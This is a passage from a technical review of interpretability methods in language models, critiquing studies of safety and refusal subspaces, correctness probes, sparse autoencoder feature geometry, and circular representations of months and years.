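Ponkshe and colleagues collected activations for 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: a set of maths problems and two sets of harmful prompts, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. At every layer, they recorded the activation of the last generated token. If harmful prompts had a subspace of their own, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. This wasn't consistently the case, and sometimes a harmful set overlapped more with the maths problems. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B,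 the result was the same when they replaced the maths problems with harmless prompts written to test refusal. They conclude that there is no evidence of a distinct safety subspace.

All the overlaps exceeded the random baseline, but that means little because the baseline assumes that activations fill every dimension, and Ponkshe and colleagues describe no centring step. In the earlier example of an offset of length 3 and individual parts of length 1, the offset accounts for 90% of the squared length. At any threshold up to 90%, the subspace for every set of prompts is just the offset, so all the overlaps are 1. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) avoids this by centring the data before comparing subspaces for different behaviours.

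Comparing the three pairs of prompt sets is a better control, because a shared offset raises all three overlaps. But the offset can also hide real differences by pushing all the overlaps towards 1. The two harmful sets also differ in form, since BeaverTails contains questions and ToxiGen contains statements about groups of people. This difference could lower their overlap even if the model represented harm the same way in both.

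More basically, two sets of activations can have identical subspaces and still be perfectly linearly separable. Suppose harmful prompts have the activations (1, 2) and (1, −2), and harmless prompts have (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Both sets have the same leading directions with the same squared lengths along them, so their overlap is 1 at every threshold. Yet the sign of the first coordinate separates them without error, and a later layer could use it to control refusal. Centring each set wouldn't lower the overlap, because it sets every first coordinate to zero. High overlap therefore can't support the paper's statement that safety "is not linearly separable".

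The measure can also miss a safety feature with little variance when researchers keep only the leading directions. A feature could also occupy a curved region that no flat subspace isolates. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces.

Their experiments on weights are more directly relevant to the proposed defences. They took the change in weights from a base model to its safety-trained version, kept the leading directions of that change, and projected later fine-tuning updates onto them. As controls, they used directions picked at random from the same change and directions from a random matrix. The leading directions retained no more of an update than the random ones did, but they had a larger effect on behaviour, raising accuracy for maths training and harmfulness for harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the leading directions as ones that matter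 for learning in general.

They describe the two effects as equal, but this doesn't hold for every model. With half the directions kept in Llama 2 7B, the leading directions gave an accuracy of 0.26 and a harmfulness score of 2.61. Both controls gave an accuracy of 0.25, and their harmfulness scores were 2.09 and 2.15. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. The leading directions therefore scored higher than random directions by about a tenth of the total rise in accuracy and about three tenths of the total rise in harmfulness. Even so, a filter built from these directions would also block useful learning.

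Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model and layer, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), a later study of model weights, examined whether different datasets lead to the same safety regions. It also concludes that separable safety subspaces are unlikely.

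### When a known feature fails the test

A low projection fraction may mean that a feature lies outside a subspace, or that the test can't detect it there. Running the test on a feature known to belong to the subspace is one way to find out. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes two cases in which such checks exposed a faulty measurement. The evidence comes from one research programme on refusal and moral judgment in four models, and covers only the errors the programme caught.

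The first case is a test of whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies in a three-dimensional "moral" subspace, built from activations on moral and non-moral texts. The test used a formatting token just before the model's reply. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions and projected them onto the subspace. The projections had 0.40 to 0.47 of the original length (the square root of the projection fraction), while 5% of random directions drawn with the covariance of the activations scored above 0.557. Because even known moral directions scored below this threshold, a low score for refusal at this token would not show that refusal lies outside the moral subspace.

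This is because activations at this token vary in few directions. Their participation ratio, measured on 240 texts, is 14.7, or about 15.7 after correcting for the number of texts. A random direction in a space of 14.7 dimensions has about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of its length in a three-dimensional subspace, whereas in 4,096 evenly filled dimensions it would have 0.03. The known directions scored about the same as the typical random value of 0.45. Reblitz-Richardson writes that they scored lower than random ones, but that comparison uses 0.557, the top end of the random range.

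A known feature that scores below the null is a warning sign, and the remedy is to measure at other tokens. In OLMo, the participation ratio is 40 or more at tokens in the request, and the known moral directions pass the check there. A low ratio alone doesn't mean the check will fail, since it succeeded in GPT-OSS-20B at a token with a ratio of about 9. Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing the ratio with its limit of n − 1, with the ratio at other tokens of the same texts, and with the ratio after shuffling each coordinate separately across texts. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. At the token before the reply, the ratio in all four models was only 4–8% of the shuffled value.

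Reblitz-Richardson also interprets this as showing that the refusal decision occupies a channel of 9 to 15 effective dimensions. But every text has the same formatting token at that position, which alone may make the activations there less varied than those of ordinary words.

The suggested alternative at such a token is to compare two directions by their cosine. In OLMo, the cosine between the refusal and moral-judgment directions was no larger than about 0.10, while the 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41. This rules out a strong connection between the two directions, but it is not evidence for Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that the model actively separates them. Cosines in 14.7 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so roughly 30% of random pairs would have one that small.

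The second case, in Qwen2.5-7B, is instead caused by massive activations, which put 59% of the variance in one coordinate. Random directions drawn with the covariance of the activations therefore nearly all point along the dominant direction, and any subspace with a component in that direction captures much of their length. This raised the 95th percentile of the null distribution to 0.92, compared with 0.26 in OLMo. Because the maximum is 1, a real feature can hardly exceed 0.92.

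The sign of this problem is a null close to its maximum. The main remedy is to standardise the activations, leaving out the early tokens that carry massive values, then recompute both the feature directions and the null. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo, which has no dominant coordinate, the conclusions were the same with and without standardising, as expected if the remedy is harmless.

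Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance instead of standardising. The two remedies led to opposite conclusions for the refusal direction, which scored 0.20 against 0.10 for the controls after standardising, but 0.21 against 0.45–0.55 after removal. When the remedies disagree like this, Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the token position or the prompt format, since no adjustment to the null can settle the question.

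### How many dimensions the model uses

Even a correctly measured spectrum shows only how activations vary. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on an easy and a hard feature, and the hard one accounted for far less of the variance, although the output depended on both. When the researchers intervened on these features, a much smaller change to the activations flipped the network's answer for the hard one. A feature with little variance can therefore be easier to change by intervention.

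Reblitz-Richardson found a similar mismatch in OLMo, using interchange interventions on 42 pairs of requests. Swapping only the highest-variance component transferred 3% of the full effect on refusal and 5% of the effect on moral judgment. Swapping three components transferred 27% and 46%. These are rough estimates, but the highest-variance component alone clearly transferred very little of either effect.

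In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine which tests can establish how many dimensions a model uses. They recorded the activations of 11 models for correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then looked for the directions along which activations vary most closely with correctness, and trained probes on one or more of them.

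The probes did best with 2 to 8 dimensions and got worse with more. In the smallest GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. Cho and colleagues infer that the correctness signal has 2 to 8 dimensions. But a probe trained on limited labelled data also gets worse when the extra dimensions add mostly noise, so the peak partly reflects the amount of data. In every model, a probe with one dimension scored only 0.02 to 0.07 below the best.

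Steering shows that a direction affects the model's answers. In Qwen2-7B, moving activations along the probe's direction changed the rate of wrong answers from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. But the experiment moved activations along one direction, so it can't show whether the model also uses seven others.

Erasure has the same limitation. Removing one direction reduced the probes' accuracy to chance in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues point out that this is always possible for a yes-or-no property, however many dimensions carry it. For example, suppose correct answers have an average activation of (1, 1, 1) and incorrect ones (−1, −1, −1). All three coordinates carry the property, but projecting out the single direction (1, 1, 1) makes the two averages equal, so a linear probe trained on what remains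 can do no better than a constant guess.

DAS can in principle put an upper limit on the number of dimensions that carry an effect, because researchers choose k, the dimension of the subspace it swaps. If swapping five dimensions has the full effect, five are enough for that contrast between inputs. Cho and colleagues varied k from 1 to 32 in five models and got the best scores when k was between 1 and 5. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect, and that DAS is the only one of their three interventions that supports a claim about the number of dimensions.

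Their reasoning about the three methods is right, but their DAS experiment doesn't establish the number of dimensions for the models. They applied DAS to stored activations and measured whether a swap flipped the prediction of a classifier they had trained. The language model never ran on the altered activations, so the limit applies to the classifier. The scores also barely depend on k. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32. In the other four models, the score with one dimension was at most 0.011 below the best. Repeating the experiment with the model's own answers as the outcome would address the original question.

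Any such number would also depend on the dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, although probes trained on HaluEval reached an AUROC of 0.99. The correctness directions from the two datasets were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.08. A subspace of a few dimensions may therefore be enough to separate correct from incorrect answers in one dataset without containing everything the model represents about correctness.

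## What can the arrangement of sparse autoencoder features show?

In a cloud of activations, each point comes from one input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a different cloud, in which each point is the direction of one dictionary entry and supposedly stands for one feature. Activations in Google's Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and an SAE for it might have 16,000 entries. Researchers can cluster the entries' directions, measure the angles between them, and read the result as a map of the network's concepts. This reading assumes that the network arranges its features meaningfully and that the SAE has found those features. The first assumption has better evidence than the second.

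Each entry has two vectors. The inner product of its encoder vector with the activation determines when the entry is active. When active, the entry adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction. Maps of concepts usually show the decoder directions.

### Why angles might carry meaning

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze many features into a few dimensions and then recover them:

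h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the vector of feature values, each column wᵢ of W is one feature's direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Every other active feature j interferes with the output for feature i in proportion to wᵢ · wⱼ.

Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If their values are 0.8 and 0, then h is 0.8, the outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU restores the correct values. If their values are 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network wrongly recovers 0.3 and 0. Sharing therefore helps only when the two features are rarely active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a ReLU decoder recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas every linear decoder misses at least half of each feature's variance.

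With 400 independent and equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, each at right angles to the others. To identify the groups, Elhage and colleagues calculated what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. In a triangle of unit vectors, the cosines are −1/2, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension. The measured values clustered at 2/3, at 1/2 (opposite pairs), at 2/5 (pentagons) and at 3/4 (tetrahedra), among others. Physicists know similar shapes from the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere.

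Chance produces a simplex of category vectors, but it wouldn't produce a pentagon, because a pentagon lies in two dimensions and five random directions in a large space span five. However, Elhage and colleagues call the structure almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly peculiar to their toy model.

The toy networks put correlated features at right angles if there was room, and close together if there wasn't. With still less room, they merged two correlated features into one direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

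*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* extends this to the correlations in real text. Its networks compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. Interference can help, because a passage containing "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". The networks barely recover "Beatles" when it is the only word in the input, but in 81% of the test passages containing it, the other words improve its reconstruction.

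The angles also depend on how many dimensions the network has. Given 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, a network arranged them in a ring if it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs with six to ten, and at right angles with twelve. In the Wikipedia networks, clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but returned when training penalised large weights. The penalty favours overlapping directions because giving every feature its own direction of length 1 adds one unit of squared weight per feature, while projecting onto the main axes of the data adds only one unit per dimension.

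### An argument that superposition leaves something out

In its simplest form, the superposition hypothesis requires only that features have nearly orthogonal directions. Jake Mendel argues in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that this can't fully describe an activation space. Suppose an SAE reconstructed the activations perfectly and every SAE feature had an accurate description. Someone could then make a copy of the space in which the same features were active on the same inputs but pointed in random directions. Mendel thinks the copy would contain much less information that a model could use.

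He gives three pieces of evidence. The weekdays lie in order on their circle, although near-orthogonality doesn't require any order. Two-dimensional maps of SAE dictionaries show related entries close together, whereas random placement would scatter them. When researchers train a larger dictionary, one entry often splits into several with related meanings and similar directions.

The copy is only a thought experiment, and it would be hard to test fairly. The later layers' weights fit the original directions, so any rearrangement would break the model. Someone would have to retrain those layers on the copy and see whether they did worse. Mendel also allows that a more sophisticated version of superposition would include the correlations between features. That version explains more than he suggests, since in the Wikipedia networks both the clusters and the order of the months came from which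 words occur together.

Mendel also warns against mistaking clusters for the structure itself. In a space where the distance between two sentences always matched their difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. A clustering method would find both groups. These groups would result from the data and the distances, but the space wouldn't be built from them. If SAE training works like clustering, an SAE could perform well on a space organised quite differently from what its features suggest.

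### Parallelograms

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure at three scales in Gemma-2-2B. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to form. They calculated the differences between all pairs of vectors and clustered them, so that each cluster would correspond to one relation. If two differences in a cluster are parallel but not equally long, their four endpoints form a trapezoid.

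The search of SAE directions "found mostly noise", so Li and colleagues turned to the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. The activations for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern didn't form a good trapezoid either. In the earliest layer, the differences between paired activations varied mainly along an axis that tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

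To remove such distractors, they projected the data using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), fitted to the relation labels to separate pairs with different relations and draw together pairs with the same relation. After this projection, the clusters were tight and the parallelograms were much better.

With this many dimensions, LDA can produce that result from random vectors with arbitrary labels, just as the nonsense categories looked tidy in plots. Suppose there are ten relations with 100 word pairs each. The variation within relations spans at most 1,000 − 10 = 990 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,314 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions with no such variation. Projecting onto those dimensions makes the 100 differences for each relation identical, so every parallelogram is perfect.

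Li and colleagues describe no test on held-out word pairs. Such a test could fit the projection to some countries and check whether it also lines up others, which would show whether the relation has a consistent direction. Shuffling the labels would show how good the parallelograms look even when the labels are meaningless. The link between the main axis and word length is sounder because it doesn't depend on LDA. But LDA removes everything that varies within a relation, not only word length, and Li and colleagues couldn't always interpret what it removed. Even if the parallelograms passed a held-out test, they would be evidence about activations and not about the SAE's dictionary.

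### Lobes

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether entries that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They took an SAE with about 16,000 entries from layer 12 and ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens, recording which entries were active in each block. They scored each pair of entries with several measures of co-occurrence, of which the *phi coefficient* worked best. It is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables:

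φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ₓn₀ₓnₓ₁nₓ₀)

Here n₁₁ counts the blocks where both entries are active, n₀₀ those where neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those where only one is. The terms under the root count the blocks where each entry is active and those where it is inactive. If two entries are each active in 20 of 100 blocks, φ is 0 when both are active in 4 blocks, the number expected by chance, and 0.69 when both are active in 15.

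Clustering the entries by φ, without using their directions, gave groups that the paper calls lobes. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues then compared the lobes with clusters based only on the cosines between decoder directions. The adjusted mutual information between the two, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled cluster labels gave. They also trained a logistic regression to predict an entry's lobe from its direction. On a held-out 20% of entries, it scored 74 standard deviations above what random directions gave.

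These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the association is. With 16,000 entries, chance scores hardly vary, so even a modest association lies many standard deviations above the chance average.

The random directions are also a weak control, because Li and colleagues paired them with the activity of the trained entries. In any SAE, direction and activity are linked, because entries with similar encoder vectors respond to similar activations and tend to have similar decoder directions. Entries active on code also have to add up to activations typical of code. If the activations for code and English differed, a dictionary that had learned nothing beyond this would probably show some lobes. A better control would use a random dictionary's own activity. Entries with similar directions co-occurred more strongly in layer 12 than in layer 0, which suggests that the link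 between direction and activity isn't the whole explanation, though the activations may simply be more clustered by topic in layer 12.

### The spectrum of the cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how much the directions vary along each PCA axis. Over the first 100 axes, the variance fell roughly as a power of the axis number. The exponent was −0.47 in layer 12, so the first axis had about nine times the variance of the hundredth. It was −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24, where the ratio was about three. Li and colleagues suggest the middle layers compress information into fewer directions.

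The null model was a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction. We learn little from rejecting it, because activations are rarely spread evenly and a dictionary trained to reconstruct them would be expected to be uneven too. It is more useful to compare the dictionary's spectrum with that of the activations. The dictionary's spectrum fell more steeply, so it isn't just a copy of the activations' spectrum, but the difference remains unexplained.

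The paper also measures how clustered the directions are, but describes the result inconsistently. It reports both strong clustering and "reduced clustering entropy" in the middle layers, but by its own definition, lower entropy means less clustering. Li and colleagues acknowledge they haven't explained why any of these structures form.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Neighbouring entries look meaningful partly because each entry has a sensible description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much such descriptions show. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. These were either the weights from before training or noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control,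 they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A language model wrote a description of each entry from the texts that activated it most. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the entry. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance.

The entries from random networks were mostly simple, such as one that responded to the word "trainers" and another that responded to "papers". A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn an entry for that word, and a language model can easily describe the entry. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained networks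 had many entries that responded to varied tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are insufficient, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing learned. They cite contrary results in which description scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and SAEs recovered much more from a trained chess network than from a random one. In their own experiments, the gap between trained and random networks was also wider in the smallest Pythia model.

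They didn't examine how the dictionary directions were arranged. But code and English use different words, so an SAE trained on a randomly initialized transformer might well have a code lobe too. Repeating Li and colleagues' analysis on such an SAE would show how much of the lobe structure comes from the text.

### Dictionaries with random directions

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of entries, both in total and active at a time. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance, yet one of these, BatchTopK, matched only 3 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth,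 TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems realistic, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

This matters for geometry because angles between directions that match no feature can't show how the features are arranged. The test was hard, with 32 features per dimension. Heap and colleagues ran a toy test with 512 features in 256 dimensions, and SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly if they had enough entries and a suitable sparsity penalty. Nobody knows which case is closer to a language model.

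Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of each SAE at random values. This table gives the results for BatchTopK. The probe uses a single entry to detect a concept such as sentiment, and chance is 0.5. The editing test swaps entries between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and measures whether the model changes the country but leaves other facts alone.

| Version | Variance explained | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
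|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder vectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version kept near its random start also scored 0.88 for the quality of its descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted versions match trained SAEs is too strong for the fully fixed versions, which clearly did worse at editing here. Across all the study's comparisons, trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30.

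The version that does match is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point, so each could be 0.8 times a random vector plus 0.6 times a learned one. Such a direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the learned vector, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Two entries with the same learned part would have a cosine of 0.36, enough to form a visible cluster. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start almost never has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but training could still bring the cosine to 0.6. However, raising the minimum cosine with the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves only a tenth of the squared length free, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

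In both versions with restricted decoder directions, the encoder could still learn when each entry should be active. Good descriptions can therefore come from the encoder while the decoder directions remain largely random, so such descriptions can't validate a map drawn from decoder directions. The starting values also persist in ordinary training. One unrestricted SAE explained 82% of the variance after a tenth of its training, compared with 86% at the end, but at that early point many of its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting values.

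Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

### Different random seeds

If the directions are properties of the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each entry in one SAE to a unique entry in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

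By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of about 32,000 entries for a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions, so a single SAE evidently misses many interpretable entries. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their entries, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the older ReLU design were more stable, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found an overlap of over 90%.

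Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. The angle between two particular SAE entries means little if one of them disappears when the SAE is trained with another seed. A lobe or a power law could persist even if the individual entries change, but researchers would have to repeat the measurement with several seeds to find out. They can't do this with the public Gemma SAEs, which Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose had all started from the same seed. Comparisons between layers of that collection, such as Li and colleagues' exponents, therefore rest on a single seed.

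### What each type of SAE assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE's design limits the shapes it can find. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so the region where it is active is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single entry can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If "small", "medium" and "large" lie in order along a line, no single entry can be active for "medium" alone.

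A TopK SAE instead keeps the k most active entries for each input. Because entries compete, their regions depend mainly on angle, which allows more flexible boundaries. But every input uses the same number of entries, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions. With k = 3, a concept gets three entries whether it needs one direction or five. A map of the dictionary would then show a tight group of entries for the concept that needs only one direction, and k would determine the size of that group.

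Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and real activations, and found that the standard types of sparse autoencoder missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into them. They also designed a new type, SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts the others missed.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a related choice between treating concepts as directions and treating them as points. A method that treats them as directions can represent a ring with a few dictionary entries that span its plane. One that treats them as points places entries around the ring as landmarks and reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of them. The same ring in the same network can therefore appear as a few widely separated directions or as a long chain of close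 neighbours.

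## Why do circles and curves appear in activations?

In language models, the vectors for the months lie on a circle, those for historical years lie on a rippled curve, and those for whole numbers rise and fall with regular periods. The statistics of ordinary text can produce these shapes, and so can PCA, so finding them doesn't show that a model learned them in order to calculate. Even when the vectors for numbers have strong periodic patterns, a simple probe may be unable to tell odd numbers from even ones.

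### A circle from a table of similarities

Suppose a model represents each season with a vector of length 1. Each vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the vectors for the two neighbouring seasons, and 0.2 with the vector for the opposite season.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
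| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The matrix is *circulant*, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

PCA finds the matrix's *eigenvectors*, lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales. Each eigenvector gives the seasons' positions along one axis, and its scaling factor, the *eigenvalue*, measures how widely the seasons spread along that axis.

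| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same value, so centring removes it. The next two have equal eigenvalues and place spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), which form a circle in calendar order. The last eigenvector moves the seasons alternately 0.22 above and below the plane of that circle.

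The circle appears because neighbouring seasons are more similar than opposite ones. If every pair had a similarity of 0.4, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.6, and the seasons would form a regular tetrahedron with no preferred plane. If we swapped the 0.5s and the 0.2s, the alternating eigenvector would have the largest eigenvalue after centring, and the main axis would separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

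The same thing happens with twelve months or any other number of evenly spaced points. The eigenvectors of a symmetric circulant matrix are sine and cosine waves, called *Fourier modes*, that complete a whole number of oscillations around the cycle. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency share an eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. This doesn't require a neural network. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) shows that PCA also finds Fourier structure in physical systems on a regular grid where every position is equivalent.

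A researcher who plots four seasons or seven weekdays sees only points and adds the curve between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that weekday activations form seven clusters around a ring, with empty arcs between them. The ring is therefore evidence that the days are arranged in order, but not that the model represents a continuous position in the week.

### The same table in ordinary text

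Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that text contains this kind of pattern. They took the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and calculated how much more often each pair occurs close together than it would by chance:

M = (P(a, b) − P(a)P(b)) / ½(P(a, b) + P(a)P(b))

M is 0 for a pair of words that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, and it is close to the pointwise mutual information that Huh and colleagues used in their convergence proof. Methods such as skip-gram learn word vectors whose inner products approximately reproduce the table of M values.

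The value of M for any two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and March have about the same association as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. This symmetry makes the months' part of the table circulant, so the word vectors for the months must lie on a circle.

The association also falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between two months. From this, Karkada and colleagues derive the variance of the wave that goes round the year n times, in the limit of many evenly spaced words:

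variance ∝ 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

Here σ is how far the association reaches, in units of half a year. Slow waves always have more variance than fast ones, so the first two axes show a circle and later axes add the faster waves.

Historical years also have translation symmetry, but the sequence has two ends because it doesn't wrap around from 2020 to 1700. The waves therefore no longer have to fit a whole number of cycles. The first wave runs from low to high along the sequence, and the second has a single hump. Plotted against each other, they form an open arch. Further waves again add ripples.

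To test this, Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the co-occurrence counts and calculated the curves that the months and years should follow. They compared these curves with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The predicted shapes matched both well. For the word vectors, the theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size, because the real co-occurrence table violates one of the theory's simplifying assumptions.

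Some of the mismatches also support the explanation. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that those years aren't interchangeable with others. "May" was out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the axes. When the prompt makes clear which "May" is meant, Gemma can use that context, and its months become more circular from layer to layer. A theory based on pairs of words can't explain that improvement.

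The researchers also compared activations for the 48 contiguous US states. Values along the main axes of these activations should vary slowly across the map. In Gemma they broadly did, but only after the researchers left out the first axis, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

The same waves let a linear probe read the year from activations on a curved path. A sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves improves the fit. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on the word vectors for 1900 to 2020, and the training error fell at about the predicted rate as they included more waves. So a successful probe for the year doesn't show that the model has a separate direction for time.

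### Why the circle survives without the months' own co-occurrences

The circle does not come only from how often the months occur near each other, because it can survive when that information is removed. Karkada and colleagues describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they instead set every month–month entry in the co-occurrence table to 0, its chance value. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order, and the similarities between months were close to the original ones.

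The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so each seasonal word helps place the months in the year. When the researchers used a much smaller table of only the 12 months and ten highly seasonal words, the months still formed a circle. The months did not form a circle when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen".

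Limiting the number of dimensions is essential because, in the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words can copy the whole table, including the erased entries. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, they can keep only the strongest patterns. The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, but the erased block always has 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

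This explanation is strongest for word vectors, because word-vector methods learn only from co-occurrence. For Gemma, the evidence is that its activations have the predicted shape, but nobody retrained it on altered text to test the explanation. Still, we should expect a circle of months in any model that learns which words go together, whether or not the model uses that circle to calculate.

### How PCA bends a straight line

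An open arch can also appear when the inputs lie in order along a line. Suppose A, B and C are evenly spaced, with a distance of 1 between neighbors. The distance from A to C should be 2, but a measure that understates long distances might give 1.5. Points with these distances can't lie on a straight line, so they form a triangle, with B 0.66 above the line from A to C.

Distances between activations can understate long gaps in time. If the similarity between the vectors for two years falls towards zero as the gap grows, the vector for 1700 is about as far from the vector for 1850 as from the vector for 2000. The vectors then can't lie on a straight line, even if only their order distinguishes the years.

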